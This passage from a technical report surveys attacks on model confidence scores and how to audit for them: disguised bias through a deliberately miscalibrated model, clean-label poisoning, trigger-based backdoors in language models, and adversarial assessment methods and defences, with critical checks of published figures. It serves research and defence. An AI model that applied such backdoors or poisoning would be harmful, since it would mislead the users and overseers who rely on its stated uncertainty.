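In a medical case study, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on heartbeat recordings and sent every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 for review. An attack at τ = 5 increased the number of wrong predictions that skipped review from 250 to 1,812. An attack at τ = 0.2 increased the number of correct predictions sent for review from 1,647 to 8,465.

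The paper's abstract describes the first result as a rise in "missed critical cases", which is too strong because the count includes every confident error, even a normal heartbeat mistaken for an abnormal one. The count also applies to only one threshold. Lee and colleagues describe accuracy as largely unchanged but give no accuracy figures for this experiment, so additional errors could explain part of the increase. The counts do support the claim that a fixed threshold lets many more errors through.

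The distortion also changed how many objects a detector for driving scenes reported. The detector evaluates 100 candidate boxes and discards those it classifies as empty with high confidence. When trained at τ = 5, it became overconfident that boxes were empty and reported almost no objects, while at τ = 0.2 it reported far too many.

### The owner: Mirage

An owner has no need to disguise an update. The dishonest lender in *Confidential Guardian* uses an attack called Mirage, which lowers confidence only for a chosen group. The lender first trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then trains it further with two different losses. Applicants outside the group get the usual cross-entropy. For those inside it, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

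KL(f(x) ‖ t),

where f(x) is the model's softmax output and t is a nearly uniform target. With K classes, the target gives

b + (1 − b)/K to the true class, and (1 − b)/K to each of the others.

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the true class's lead in the target probabilities (the paper calls it ε, but this report uses ε for the perturbation budget). With two classes and b = 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the other. The model still predicts that a creditworthy applicant will repay, but a rule that requires a confidence of at least 0.7 rejects the applicant as "uncertain".

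Without that lead, the attack would be easy to notice. When the researchers set b to 0 on the credit data, accuracy within the group fell from 93.6 to 51.3 per cent, barely better than random guessing. With the values of b in the table, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset.

| Data and targeted group | Share of data | b | Accuracy in group, before | After | ECE, before | After | Gap in targeted bin |
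|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.20 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult (income prediction): married, professional job | 8.4% | 0.10 | 76.3% | 76.3% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| UTKFace (age prediction): white men | 22.9% | 0.15 | 61.7% | 61.8% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes): willow trees | 1.0% | 0.15 | 92.0% | 92.2% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |

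The last column gives the difference between accuracy and confidence in the bin where Mirage places the images it targets. This difference is a more useful warning than the overall ECE, which a small group of images can barely change. For willow, the reported rise in ECE is 0.116, but changing the confidence of 1 per cent of the images can raise it by at most 0.02, even if every one of them moves to a different bin. Unless the calculation used a different sample, the extra training must also have changed the scores of other images. A more careful attacker would raise the overall ECE much less.

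Even the gap between accuracy and confidence in a single bin can understate the effect on the targeted group. In the credit test, the group's accuracy was 0.94 and its target confidence was 0.6, a gap of 0.34. The gap measured across the whole bin was only 0.114, probably because the bin also contained applicants about whom the model was really unsure. Comparing accuracy with confidence within the group would avoid this dilution, but the auditor has to suspect the right group.

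### Checking a secret model

A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, and a proof that it ran the model correctly would not help, because the bias is in the model. *Confidential Guardian* includes a mathematical construction that adds neurons to an existing network so that only inputs within chosen ranges receive altered logits. The proposed check therefore tests calibration, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it:

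1. The lender commits to its model, which prevents it from swapping the model during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled examples. The lender runs the model on each one and proves that the output came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the predictions into confidence bins and checks that accuracy and mean confidence differ by no more than a tolerance α in every bin.
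4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The time and communication required depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the credit model took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per example, so the 9,000 examples in that test would take about an hour and use about 25 gigabytes. For the face model, a ResNet-50, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so its 4,741 reference images would take 18 days and use about 6 terabytes on the same hardware.

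Choosing α is also difficult. The paper suggests that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, but the protocol applies the limit to each bin separately. In a bin of 100 predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.6, chance alone typically shifts the accuracy by 0.05. The bin needs about 1,000 predictions to keep this chance error within 0.03 in 95 per cent of audits.

The reference set must also include people from the targeted group. The gap that reveals the attack shrank as the researchers removed these people from the set, and an auditor who does not know which group to look for may sample too few of them. A lender can make detection harder by choosing a larger b. On the credit data, raising b from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.042. However, it also made the group's scores overlap much more with everyone else's, so a threshold would separate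 the group less cleanly.

A failed audit does not prove discrimination, since honestly trained models can also be miscalibrated. A pass covers only the committed model, so the lender would still have to prove that its answers to real applicants come from that model.

### A data supplier: making one unfamiliar input look certain

A supplier of training data controls only some of the examples, not the loss or the learning rate. A malicious supplier could mislabel those examples, but a person checking the data might notice. Clean-label poisoning instead uses correctly labeled examples. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) constructs images that look like ordinary members of one class but whose features inside the network nearly match those of a chosen target. Training on these images makes the network misclassify the target as a member of that class,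 but barely reduces performance on other inputs.

*Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (2023) applies this idea to uncertainty estimates. The attacker targets an unfamiliar input that the model would normally reject. The planted examples make the model falsely confident in the region around that input, so it later accepts the input unaltered. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Huimin Zeng and colleagues had achieved a similar result by perturbing the input when the model was in use. The 2023 study tested poisoning on image collections and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty methods can be "extremely vulnerable". The attacker has to know in advance which input they want the model to accept.

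Data suppliers can also aim for the opposite result. *Confidential Guardian* describes work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which poisoned data make a classifier abstain on many inputs, leaving people or a slower system to handle them.

Later research extended the problem to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A larger set signals more uncertainty. The method uses held-out calibration data to decide how large the sets should be, so a malicious supplier can tamper with that data as well as the training data. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, defend against this by dividing both kinds of data, so that each planted example affects only one part. They train classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combine their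 scores, then calibrate several prediction sets on separate parts of the calibration data and combine those.

### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted backdoors that raise uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. They first recorded each model's own answers to 2,000 questions, then fine-tuned the model on this data, with the trigger in half the prompts. On those prompts, one part of the loss pushes the options' probabilities towards equality. Another part, a cross-entropy loss on the recorded answers, is meant to keep the original choice the most probable. The triggers were a short inserted string, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and a prompt rewritten in the style of Shakespeare.

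With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on every test question for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and on 97.2 per cent for Yi-34B. (The abstract gives 100 per cent for all four.) The study measures uncertainty by entropy and by the size of the conformal prediction set, and reports the lower of the two success rates. But it counts any increase as a success, even one more option in the set, so a rate of 100 per cent does not show that uncertainty rose by much.

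The backdoor carried over to medical exam questions, though on Mistral it worked for only 57.2 per cent of them. Fine-tuning the attacked Mistral model on another 2,000 clean questions did not remove the backdoor, leaving its success rate at 100 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent of the model's weights closest to zero reduced the rate only to 76.8 per cent. These models are now several generations old, and the experiments do not cover free-form answers or backdoors that make wrong answers look certain.

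### Access, persistence and traces in an audit

Rounded outputs and query limits can hide the signals needed to attack a model already in use, and sensor noise and image compression can spoil a carefully built perturbation, as Lee and colleagues point out. Training-time attackers avoid these obstacles, but they need access at an earlier stage. Unless they use a backdoor, they don't have to alter the deployed model's inputs. The effect of the attack lasts until someone retrains or repairs the model.

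| Attack | Access needed | How long it lasts | Where an audit can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing an input in use | The input, plus the model, queries or a stand-in | One input at a time | Only in tests that attack the inputs |
| Temperature scaling attack | Control of training on some clients | Until retraining without the attackers; recalibration did not reliably undo it | Mean confidence and signed ECE on ordinary test data |
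| Mirage | Ownership of the model | As long as the owner keeps the model | Calibration by bin or group, if the data include the victims |
| Clean-label poisoning | Some of the training data, and a target chosen in advance | Until retraining without the planted data | The target itself; possibly the origin of the data |
| Backdoor | Fine-tuning of the model, and a trigger in the prompt | Survived fine-tuning on clean data in one test | Inputs that contain the trigger |

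The temperature scaling attack distorts the confidence score on nearly every input, so a few hundred representative examples with known answers can reveal a shift as large as the one on CIFAR-10. But in federated learning the server may have no such examples, because the data stay with the clients. Narrower attacks are harder to find even with plenty of data. A model with a backdoor can have a normal ECE on a test set of 10,000 ordinary inputs, and adding more ordinary inputs will not change that.

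## Running an assessment and catching false results

Tests on ordinary inputs can't show what an attacker could do with altered ones, so the assessor has to attack the system. Because a weak attack makes any system look safe, the assessor should doubt a good result more than a bad one.

### Fix the system and the pass marks first

The assessor tests everything between the file the system receives and the decision it makes. This includes resizing and compression, the classifier, any recalibration of its scores, the acceptance threshold and the rule for rejected cases. All stay fixed once testing begins. The operator should choose the threshold and fit the recalibration on separate clean data, because tuning either on the test inputs makes the results look better than they will be in use.

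The assessor then runs the clean test inputs through the system and stores the predicted label and score for each one. These records give the clean accuracy, the coverage and selective risk at the threshold, and the mean confidence of right predictions and of wrong ones. They also let the assessor check later whether an attack changed a label.

Before attacking, the assessor writes down the attacker's goal, access and budget (including the norm). They also write down the pass mark, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can pass almost any system.

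The sample has to contain enough wrong predictions, since these are the cases that an overconfidence attack pushes past the threshold. Obadinma and colleagues, for example, attacked 500 traffic signs, but their ResNet was 97.2 per cent accurate and got only about 14 of them wrong. That is enough to show a large change in ECE, but too few to estimate precisely what share of errors pass a threshold. If seven of the 14 passed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 23 to 77 per cent. With 50 out of 100 it would run from 40 to 60 per cent, but finding 100 errors at this accuracy takes about 3,600 images.

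An assessor can save effort by attacking every wrong prediction and only a sample of the right ones, but must then weight the two groups by their true shares when calculating selective risk or ECE. Reusing a list of inputs from a label test is a worse mistake than leaving out the weights. Such lists often contain only inputs that the classifier gets right, so the overconfidence attack would have no wrong predictions whose confidence it could raise.

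### Attack at several budgets and keep the worst result

The budgets should range from changes too small to alter most labels to the stated limit. Small budgets matter because confidence can collapse at much smaller budgets than accuracy does. If the attacker submits image files, the smallest useful budget is one step of 1/255.

At each budget, the assessor runs separate attacks to change the label, lower confidence and raise confidence. Each attack needs several loss functions, because no single one works best on every system. To lower confidence, for example, the assessor can close the gap between the top two classes or push all the probabilities towards equality. If the system uses a separate uncertainty score, the assessor should attack both that score and the softmax confidence. Each search should also start from several random points.

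For each input and aim, the assessor keeps the most harmful valid result found with any objective, restart or budget up to the limit. This corrects for attacks that overshoot at a large budget.

After a confidence attack, the assessor saves the altered input in the format the attacker would submit, runs it through the complete system again and compares the new label with the stored one. If the label has changed, the result doesn't count as a confidence-targeted attack. If the system has random components, the assessor should repeat the check many times and report how often the label changes.

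The report should also state how much of the budget the attacks used. With white-box access and a budget of 0.005, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on ResNet50 changed pixels by 0.00225 on average. The attack can use the full budget on wrong predictions when it moves them away from the boundary. If it did, it used about 0.0014 on the right ones. Galil and El-Yaniv regard the unused budget as a sign that the attack could be stronger. Some of it is unavoidable, since a longer step in the same direction would change the label, but halving the step after each failure leaves more unused than necessary. Trying five more lengths by bisection, between the step that worked and the last one that failed, would recover nearly all of the budget lost to halving.

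Query counts show how practical an attack is, but assessors have to state which inputs the counts cover. For attacks on one defended network, Obadinma and colleagues report a mean of 0.1 queries and a median of 4. These figures can't describe the same inputs, because if half the attacks take at least four queries, the mean is at least two.

An assessment also needs to state whether the spread across runs comes from restarting the attack or retraining the model. When an assessor restarts an attack on one model, the worst result is the relevant one, because an attacker would keep it too. Differences between separately trained models matter when the assessor wants to know whether a training method works. Obadinma and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer three times on Caltech-101, and its clean ECE was 0.137 with a spread of 0.059, so a single model could have given a quite different result.

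The last comparison is between the attack and random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much damage, either the system is fragile even without an attacker or the attack's search adds nothing. An attack that makes 1,000 queries has 1,000 chances to find a harmful image, so a fair comparison also takes 1,000 samples of noise and uses the most harmful one that preserves the label.

### How extreme confidence hides weaknesses

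A classifier can appear robust only because its scores are extreme. The two-class linear classifier from the first section gives one image a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. A small edit that lowers the margin to 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88, so the attacker can tell that the edit helps. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the labels unchanged but raises the margin to 300, and the same edit then lowers it to 200. The computer rounds both confidences to 1, so the edit appears to do nothing. The gradient also disappears, as it did with defensive distillation. The slope of the confidence with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.045 at a margin of 3 and about 10⁻¹³⁰ at a margin of 300.

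Dividing the logits by a large number has a similar effect. It pushes all the confidences very close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the attacker again sees hardly any difference between a useful edit and a useless one.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on text classifiers. They took DeBERTa, a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and divided its logits by a very small temperature to make it overconfident or by a very large one to make it underconfident. Neither change affects the model's predicted labels, so every altered review that fools the original model also fools the rescaled ones. Yet making the model overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack, from 17.8 to 54.4 per cent on the film reviews and from 31.6 to 84.8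 per cent on a set of news articles.

To explain the rise, Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked words by importance for the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the attack often started with the wrong words.

Developers can also create this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues found it in DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that rescales each training gradient to a fixed length. The resulting model had a mean confidence of 99.97 per cent and seemed about three times as robust as an ordinary one. The rescaling caused the overconfidence, which disappeared without it and appeared when they added it to ordinary training. A likely reason is that ordinary training steps shrink as the errors shrink, whereas fixed-length steps keep pushing the logits apart.

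The correction takes three steps:

1. Find the temperature T that minimises the NLL on clean, labelled validation data.
2. Attack a copy of the model that divides its logits by T.
3. Run the altered inputs through the original system and measure the damage there.

Any altered input that fools the copy also fools the original. The table gives accuracy on the film reviews under TextFooler. For the last column, the researchers chose the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy when they attacked the validation data.

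| Model | No attack | TextFooler, uncorrected | Temperature fitted to clean data | Temperature chosen by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Underconfident | 89.0% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary, with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | – |

The simple correction removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the overconfident models but did not help with the underconfident one. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for that model because it must lie between 0 and 1. Their figures show that the fitting barely worked, since the mean confidence was 50.00007 per cent before and 50.00004 per cent after. An assessor should therefore check that the corrected copy gives ordinary-looking scores before attacking it. Searching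 over 1/T instead of T also helps, because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T and so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

Raina and colleagues recommend the simple temperature correction as the minimum for every robustness test. Choosing the temperature by attack is slower, and against a remote system it takes many similar queries, which the operator might notice. Building attacks on another model is a poor substitute. DDi-AT was still 52.5 per cent accurate on altered reviews built using the ordinary model, compared with 18.4 per cent after the temperature correction. Platt scaling, a more flexible form of recalibration, was unstable and sometimes made the model look even more robust than it was.

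A large spread between training runs can also be a sign of a false result. One version of DDi-AT had a mean accuracy of 50.6 per cent under a different word-swapping attack, with a spread of 21.2 points. After correction, the mean fell to 28.1 per cent and the spread to 2.1 points, which suggests that only some of the runs had produced the illusion of robustness.

For confidence attacks, the corrected copy is useful only for the search. The assessment should report the damage to the score that the deployed system uses. If an attack lowers a margin from 300 to 10, the original model's confidence is still 0.99995, and an operator with a threshold of 0.9 still accepts the prediction.

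### Attack through the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Suppose the linear classifier's owner adds a filter that replaces each block of four pixels with its average. If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, an attack that ignores the filter partly cancels itself out, because it pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. It lowers the margin by about 50 × ε, compared with 200 × ε without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter moves all four pixels of a block together, in whichever direction lowers the margin, and lowers it by about 75 × ε. With ε = 0.05 and a margin of 3, the first attack leaves a margin of 0.5 and does not change the label, while the adaptive attack lowers the margin by 3.75, which is enough to change it.

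The filter makes the classifier harder to attack, but leaving it out of the search for attacks would exaggerate the benefit. Testing the classifier without the filter would be no better, since nobody uses the system that way.

To adapt an attack, the assessor includes the defence in every gradient calculation or query. Some defences make the gradients useless. Raina and colleagues cite work on image classifiers by Athalye and colleagues, who described gradients that are shattered, random, or vanishing or exploding. Each type needs its own remedy. If the defence rounds the input, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the assessor can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient but still apply it when checking the result. Averaging over many runs deals with random gradients, as it does for dropout, and the temperature correction deals with vanishing ones.

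Other defences mislead searches that rely on scores. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly changes a network's logits so that an attacker who follows the scores moves in the wrong direction. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 under the maximum miscalibration attack from 0.606 to 0.225. The mean number of queries also fell from 73 to 8. Attacking a genuinely more robust network would normally take more queries, so the fall suggests that the search stopped early.

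This doesn't show that AAA fails, but an assessor can't establish that it works by using an attack that relies on the misleading scores. An assessor with full access can run the search on the original logits and then measure the confidence that the defended system reports. An assessor without that access can take gradients from a stand-in model and use the defended system only to check labels.

Four comparisons help to expose a broken attack:

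- A white-box attack should do at least as much harm as a black-box one.
- Many small steps should do at least as much harm as one large step.
- A larger budget should never do less harm.
- With no limit on the change, a label attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the whole image. An overconfidence attack should likewise bring almost any prediction to the highest confidence that the classifier gives that label on other inputs.

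If any of these comparisons fails, the assessor should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the system. An attack that passes all four may still be weak, because every version of it may share the same fault.

### Too few iterations, and an ECE that depends on its bins

A search that stops too soon underestimates the damage an attack can do. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the attack did heavy damage in 100 iterations but had not reached its full effect. An assessor should plot the damage against the number of iterations, continue until the curve is flat, and then double the number once more. The curve can also flatten because the search is stuck, so it is worth repeating the search with a different objective.

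The choice of bins can make the same attack look mild or severe, so the assessor should fix the bins in advance and repeat the calculation with other numbers of bins. Checking the result against two bounds can also catch faulty ECE code. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, or larger than the average distance between each confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Raina and colleagues report an ECE of 48.8 per cent for their ordinary model. On the clean test data, its accuracy was 89.0 per cent and its mean confidence 97.1 per cent, so its ECE there must lie between 8 and 14 per cent. The reported figure must come from other data or a faulty calculation. For the underconfident model, they note that standard code failed because every confidence was so close to 50 per cent, so they calculated the error by hand.

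### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack succeeds on the deployed system, it proves the system is vulnerable on that input, because anyone can run the altered input again and get the same result. If it fails, a harmful change may still exist that the search did not find. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on the system's vulnerability, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The underestimate can be large. The uncorrected attack lowered the accuracy of Raina and colleagues' overconfident model by 35 percentage points, and the corrected attack lowered it by 71.

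A limited sample adds a separate uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 500 inputs in a random sample, its success rate on similar inputs is probably below 0.6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Testing more inputs would narrow that range, but it would not show whether a better attack could succeed. Only a proof that covers every change within the budget can rule that out.

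A careful report lists the attacks used, the attacker's access and budget, and the largest number of errors the system accepted under those attacks, rather than calling the system "secure".

### A complete report, with invented figures

A hypothetical insurer uses a classifier to sort photographs of damaged cars into ten repair categories. The system pays a claim automatically if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.90 and sends the rest to an engineer. Claimants supply the photographs, and some of them would profit from a wrong category.

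**System and sample.** The assessor freezes the image resizing, the classifier, its recalibration and the 0.90 threshold. The test set has 5,000 photographs that the developers have not used. The classifier labels 4,600 of them correctly and 400 incorrectly.

The attacker has full access to the model and may change each pixel value by up to 2/255. A claimant would not normally have this much access, so the test covers the case in which someone leaks the model.

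To pass, the system must label at least 85 per cent of the photographs correctly under attack. No more than 2 per cent of the predictions it accepts may be wrong, and it must still accept at least half of the photographs.

The assessor runs gradient attacks and query searches through the complete system, using several objectives with ten restarts each, at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. After each confidence attack, the assessor saves the image as a file and confirms that its label is unchanged. The table gives the results at 2/255. Its noise row shows the result for the highest-confidence image from 1,000 random draws.

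| Test | Labels correct | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Share accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.0% | 3,810 | 40 | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 92.0% | 3,835 | 46 | 77.6% | 1.2% |
| Underconfidence | 92.0% | 2,900 | 10 | 58.2% | 0.3% |
| Overconfidence | 92.0% | 4,370 | 190 | 91.2% | 4.2% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 92.0% | 2,900 | 190 | 61.8% | 6.1% |

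The classifier passes the label test. The label attacks make another 290 predictions wrong, leaving 86.2 per cent correct. None of the new errors reaches a confidence of 0.90, even when the attack continues past the decision boundary, so an engineer would see them all.

**The system fails the confidence test.** The overconfidence attack raises the number of wrong predictions that pass the threshold from 40 to 190, out of 400. The additional 150 are 42 per cent of the 360 errors that the system rejected before the attack (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 47 per cent). Accuracy is still 92.0 per cent, so monitoring it would not detect the attack. The system fails even at 1/255, where 102 wrong predictions pass and make up 2.4 per cent of accepted predictions.

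Gradient attacks alone cause 171 wrong predictions to be accepted, query searches alone cause 158, and the two together cause 190. Raising the query limit from 1,000 to 5,000 increases the combined count from 184 to 190, and raising it to 10,000 adds none. Attacks that raise confidence use almost the whole budget. The mean confidence on clean photographs is 0.93, so extreme confidence scores are not hiding a weakness in the labels.

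The insurer can use the labels to sort claims, but it should not pay claims automatically based on the confidence score while claimants control the image files. Changing the threshold isn't enough to make this system pass. When the assessor tries 0.97, the overconfidence attack gets only 38 wrong predictions accepted, but the underconfidence attack cuts the share of accepted photographs to 41 per cent, below the required half.

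## Defences and detection

An operator whose system fails a confidence test, as the insurer's did, can correct the scores, retrain the network or screen out altered inputs. Obadinma and colleagues compared nine defences that correct scores or change the training. They tested each one against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in right predictions and raises it in wrong ones. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

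| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Clean ECE, CIFAR-100 | Attacked ECE, CIFAR-100 | Attacked ECE, Caltech-101 | Attacked ECE, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
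| Confidence penalty (DCA) | 86.6% | 0.049 | 0.604 | 0.418 | 0.389 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 88.2% | 0.033 | 0.609 | 0.429 | 0.384 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

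### Recalibration

Temperature scaling calibrates confidence well on clean data but barely helps under attack. The CIFAR-100 network was slightly overconfident before the attack, so the temperature fitted to clean data should be above 1 and lower the confidence of every prediction. Under attack, the correct predictions already have far too little confidence, so lowering it further increases their calibration error.

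Multi-domain temperature scaling chooses a separate temperature for each input. Obadinma and colleagues fitted it on clean images and on images from underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, so that it could raise confidence after the first kind of attack and lower it after the second. It helped little, partly, they suggest, because it is difficult to recognise which attack an image has undergone.

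The spline method passes each confidence through a smooth curve fitted to held-out data. Its ECE varies widely, from the worst in the CIFAR-100 column to some of the better values elsewhere. On Caltech-101, the mean number of queries fell from 183 to 4.5, which suggests that the scores were of little use in guiding the attack's search. This would happen if the curve were nearly flat over part of its range, because useful and useless changes to the image would then produce almost the same score. The low ECE may therefore be a result of the search stalling.

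### Compression scaling

Compression scaling rests on the observation that an accurate classifier is usually confident, so an attack does most of its damage by lowering confidence. The defence moves all scores back up. It divides the confidence range into 15 bins and squeezes every score into the top three or four, using a different temperature for each input to reach the desired value. With three bins, the new range runs from 0.8 to 1, and a confidence p becomes

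0.8 + 0.2 × p.

The effect on the ECE is easy to reproduce. After the attack on the undefended ResNet, confidence averaged roughly 0.44 for right predictions and 0.95 for wrong ones, by the estimate given earlier. Compression turns these into 0.89 and 0.99. If right and wrong predictions fall into separate bins, the ECE is

0.88 × (1 − 0.888) + 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.217,

almost exactly the published 0.218. No attack could push it above 0.88 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.296, because the score can no longer fall below 0.8.

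Compression scaling can help a person who reads the confidence score, but it does not improve selective classification because it keeps scores in the same order. Wrong predictions that ranked above right ones still do, and the AURC does not change. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 would now accept everything that originally scored at least 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would make the system accept and reject exactly the same inputs as it did without the defence. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that operators can still filter out the lowest-scoring predictions, but under this attack those are mostly the right ones.

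The published clean ECE of 0.051 also needs checking. The undefended network's mean confidence was 0.916, which the three-bin formula would raise to 0.98, about 0.10 above the network's accuracy. The ECE cannot be smaller than that difference, so the published figure may describe the scores before compression.

The attacker probably did not see the compressed scores either. An underconfidence search stops once the top two classes are nearly level, which cannot happen when the top class always scores at least 0.8, yet the query counts are close to those for the undefended network on all three datasets. Knowing about this defence would gain the attacker little, though, because the change that lowers the original confidence most also lowers the compressed confidence most.

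### AAA: scores that mislead the search

AAA depends much more on the attacker's ignorance. A simplified version divides the margins into bands one unit wide and reverses the order within each band, so that a true margin of 3.4 is reported as 3.6. Suppose an attacker who wants to lower the margin tries a change that brings the true margin down to 3.2. The reported margin rises to 3.8, so the attacker discards the change. Another change raises the true margin to 3.7, but the reported margin falls to 3.3, so the attacker keeps it. Small changes therefore lead the attacker the wrong way, and only a change large enough to leave the band shows its true direction. The label stays the same, and the reported margin is never off by more than one unit.

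An attacker who knows the bands can undo the reversal of the scores, and the adapted attacks described earlier do not rely on the altered scores. The main comparison applied the same Square Attack search to every defence, so the ECE of 0.225 was measured against an attacker who trusted the scores. AAA also worsened the calibration of the Vision Transformer (ViT) on clean data, raising its ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.064 to 0.106.

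### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training attacks each batch of images during training and teaches the network to label the altered versions correctly. It solves

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum taken over all δ within the budget,

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. In practice PGD finds an approximate maximum, at the price of extra gradient calculations for every batch.

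Obadinma and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 only on attacked images, with a budget of 0.1, twice that of the test attack. On CIFAR-100, the ECE under attack fell from 0.606 to 0.431, but accuracy fell by nine percentage points. The trade-off was much better on the traffic signs, where ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.160 and accuracy fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent.

Their own variant trains on confidence attacks instead. Each batch contains an underconfident and an overconfident version of every image, both with the predicted label unchanged, and the training adds the two losses. The variant protected the ResNet less than ordinary adversarial training did on all three datasets, although it seems better suited to the threat. A likely reason is that it trained on the white-box attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for a strong one. That attack had raised the undefended ResNet's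 ECE on CIFAR-100 only to 0.187. The variant did keep more accuracy, 84.2 per cent against 79.0 for ordinary adversarial training.

Two methods that change training without using attacks, DCA and SAM, made almost no difference. DCA penalises any gap between accuracy and mean confidence within a batch, and SAM searches for weights around which the loss is uniformly low. Networks trained on very uneven numbers of images per class were somewhat easier to miscalibrate.

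Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced an earlier method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, in 2020. It trains the network to give attacked inputs low confidence, so that a threshold can filter them out. This suits label attacks, since a system that accepts only scores above 0.9 will reject a wrong label with a confidence of 0.2. But an underconfidence attacker wants the input to be rejected, so this training may make the attack easier.

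### The dispute over adversarial training

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against ACE, their one-step attack on the confidence ranking. They compared just one adversarially trained network, an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, with an ordinary EfficientNetB0. The table gives AURC values multiplied by 1,000. The value for the worst possible ranking is calculated from each network's error rate.

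| Attack | Ordinary network | AdvProp network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Worst possible ranking | 558 | 574 |

The conclusion is right for the larger budgets, where both networks do equally badly and the white-box attack does nearly all the damage it can. At the smaller white-box budget, the AURC of the AdvProp network rose by 71, less than a third of the ordinary network's rise of 222. An attacker can remove this advantage with a budget of 0.005, which is just over one step on a 255-step colour scale.

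Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training concentrates on large changes that cross the decision boundary and neglects the small ones ACE uses. They suggest training with ACE or with various smaller budgets. Training on calibration attacks gave disappointing results, which is some evidence against training with ACE, but those attacks were weaker than ACE.

Ledda and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, beginning with a theoretical argument. Suppose that among inputs identical to x, a share z belongs to class A and the rest to class B. With unlimited data, ordinary training reaches its lowest loss when the network gives class A a probability of exactly z. During adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever class is correct. If α is the probability of class A before the attack, and the attacker can lower the correct class's probability by β, the average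 loss is

−z × ln(α − β) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − α − β),

which is lowest when

α = z − β × (2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network gives class A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training moves every probability towards one half, so it makes the network underconfident on clean inputs.

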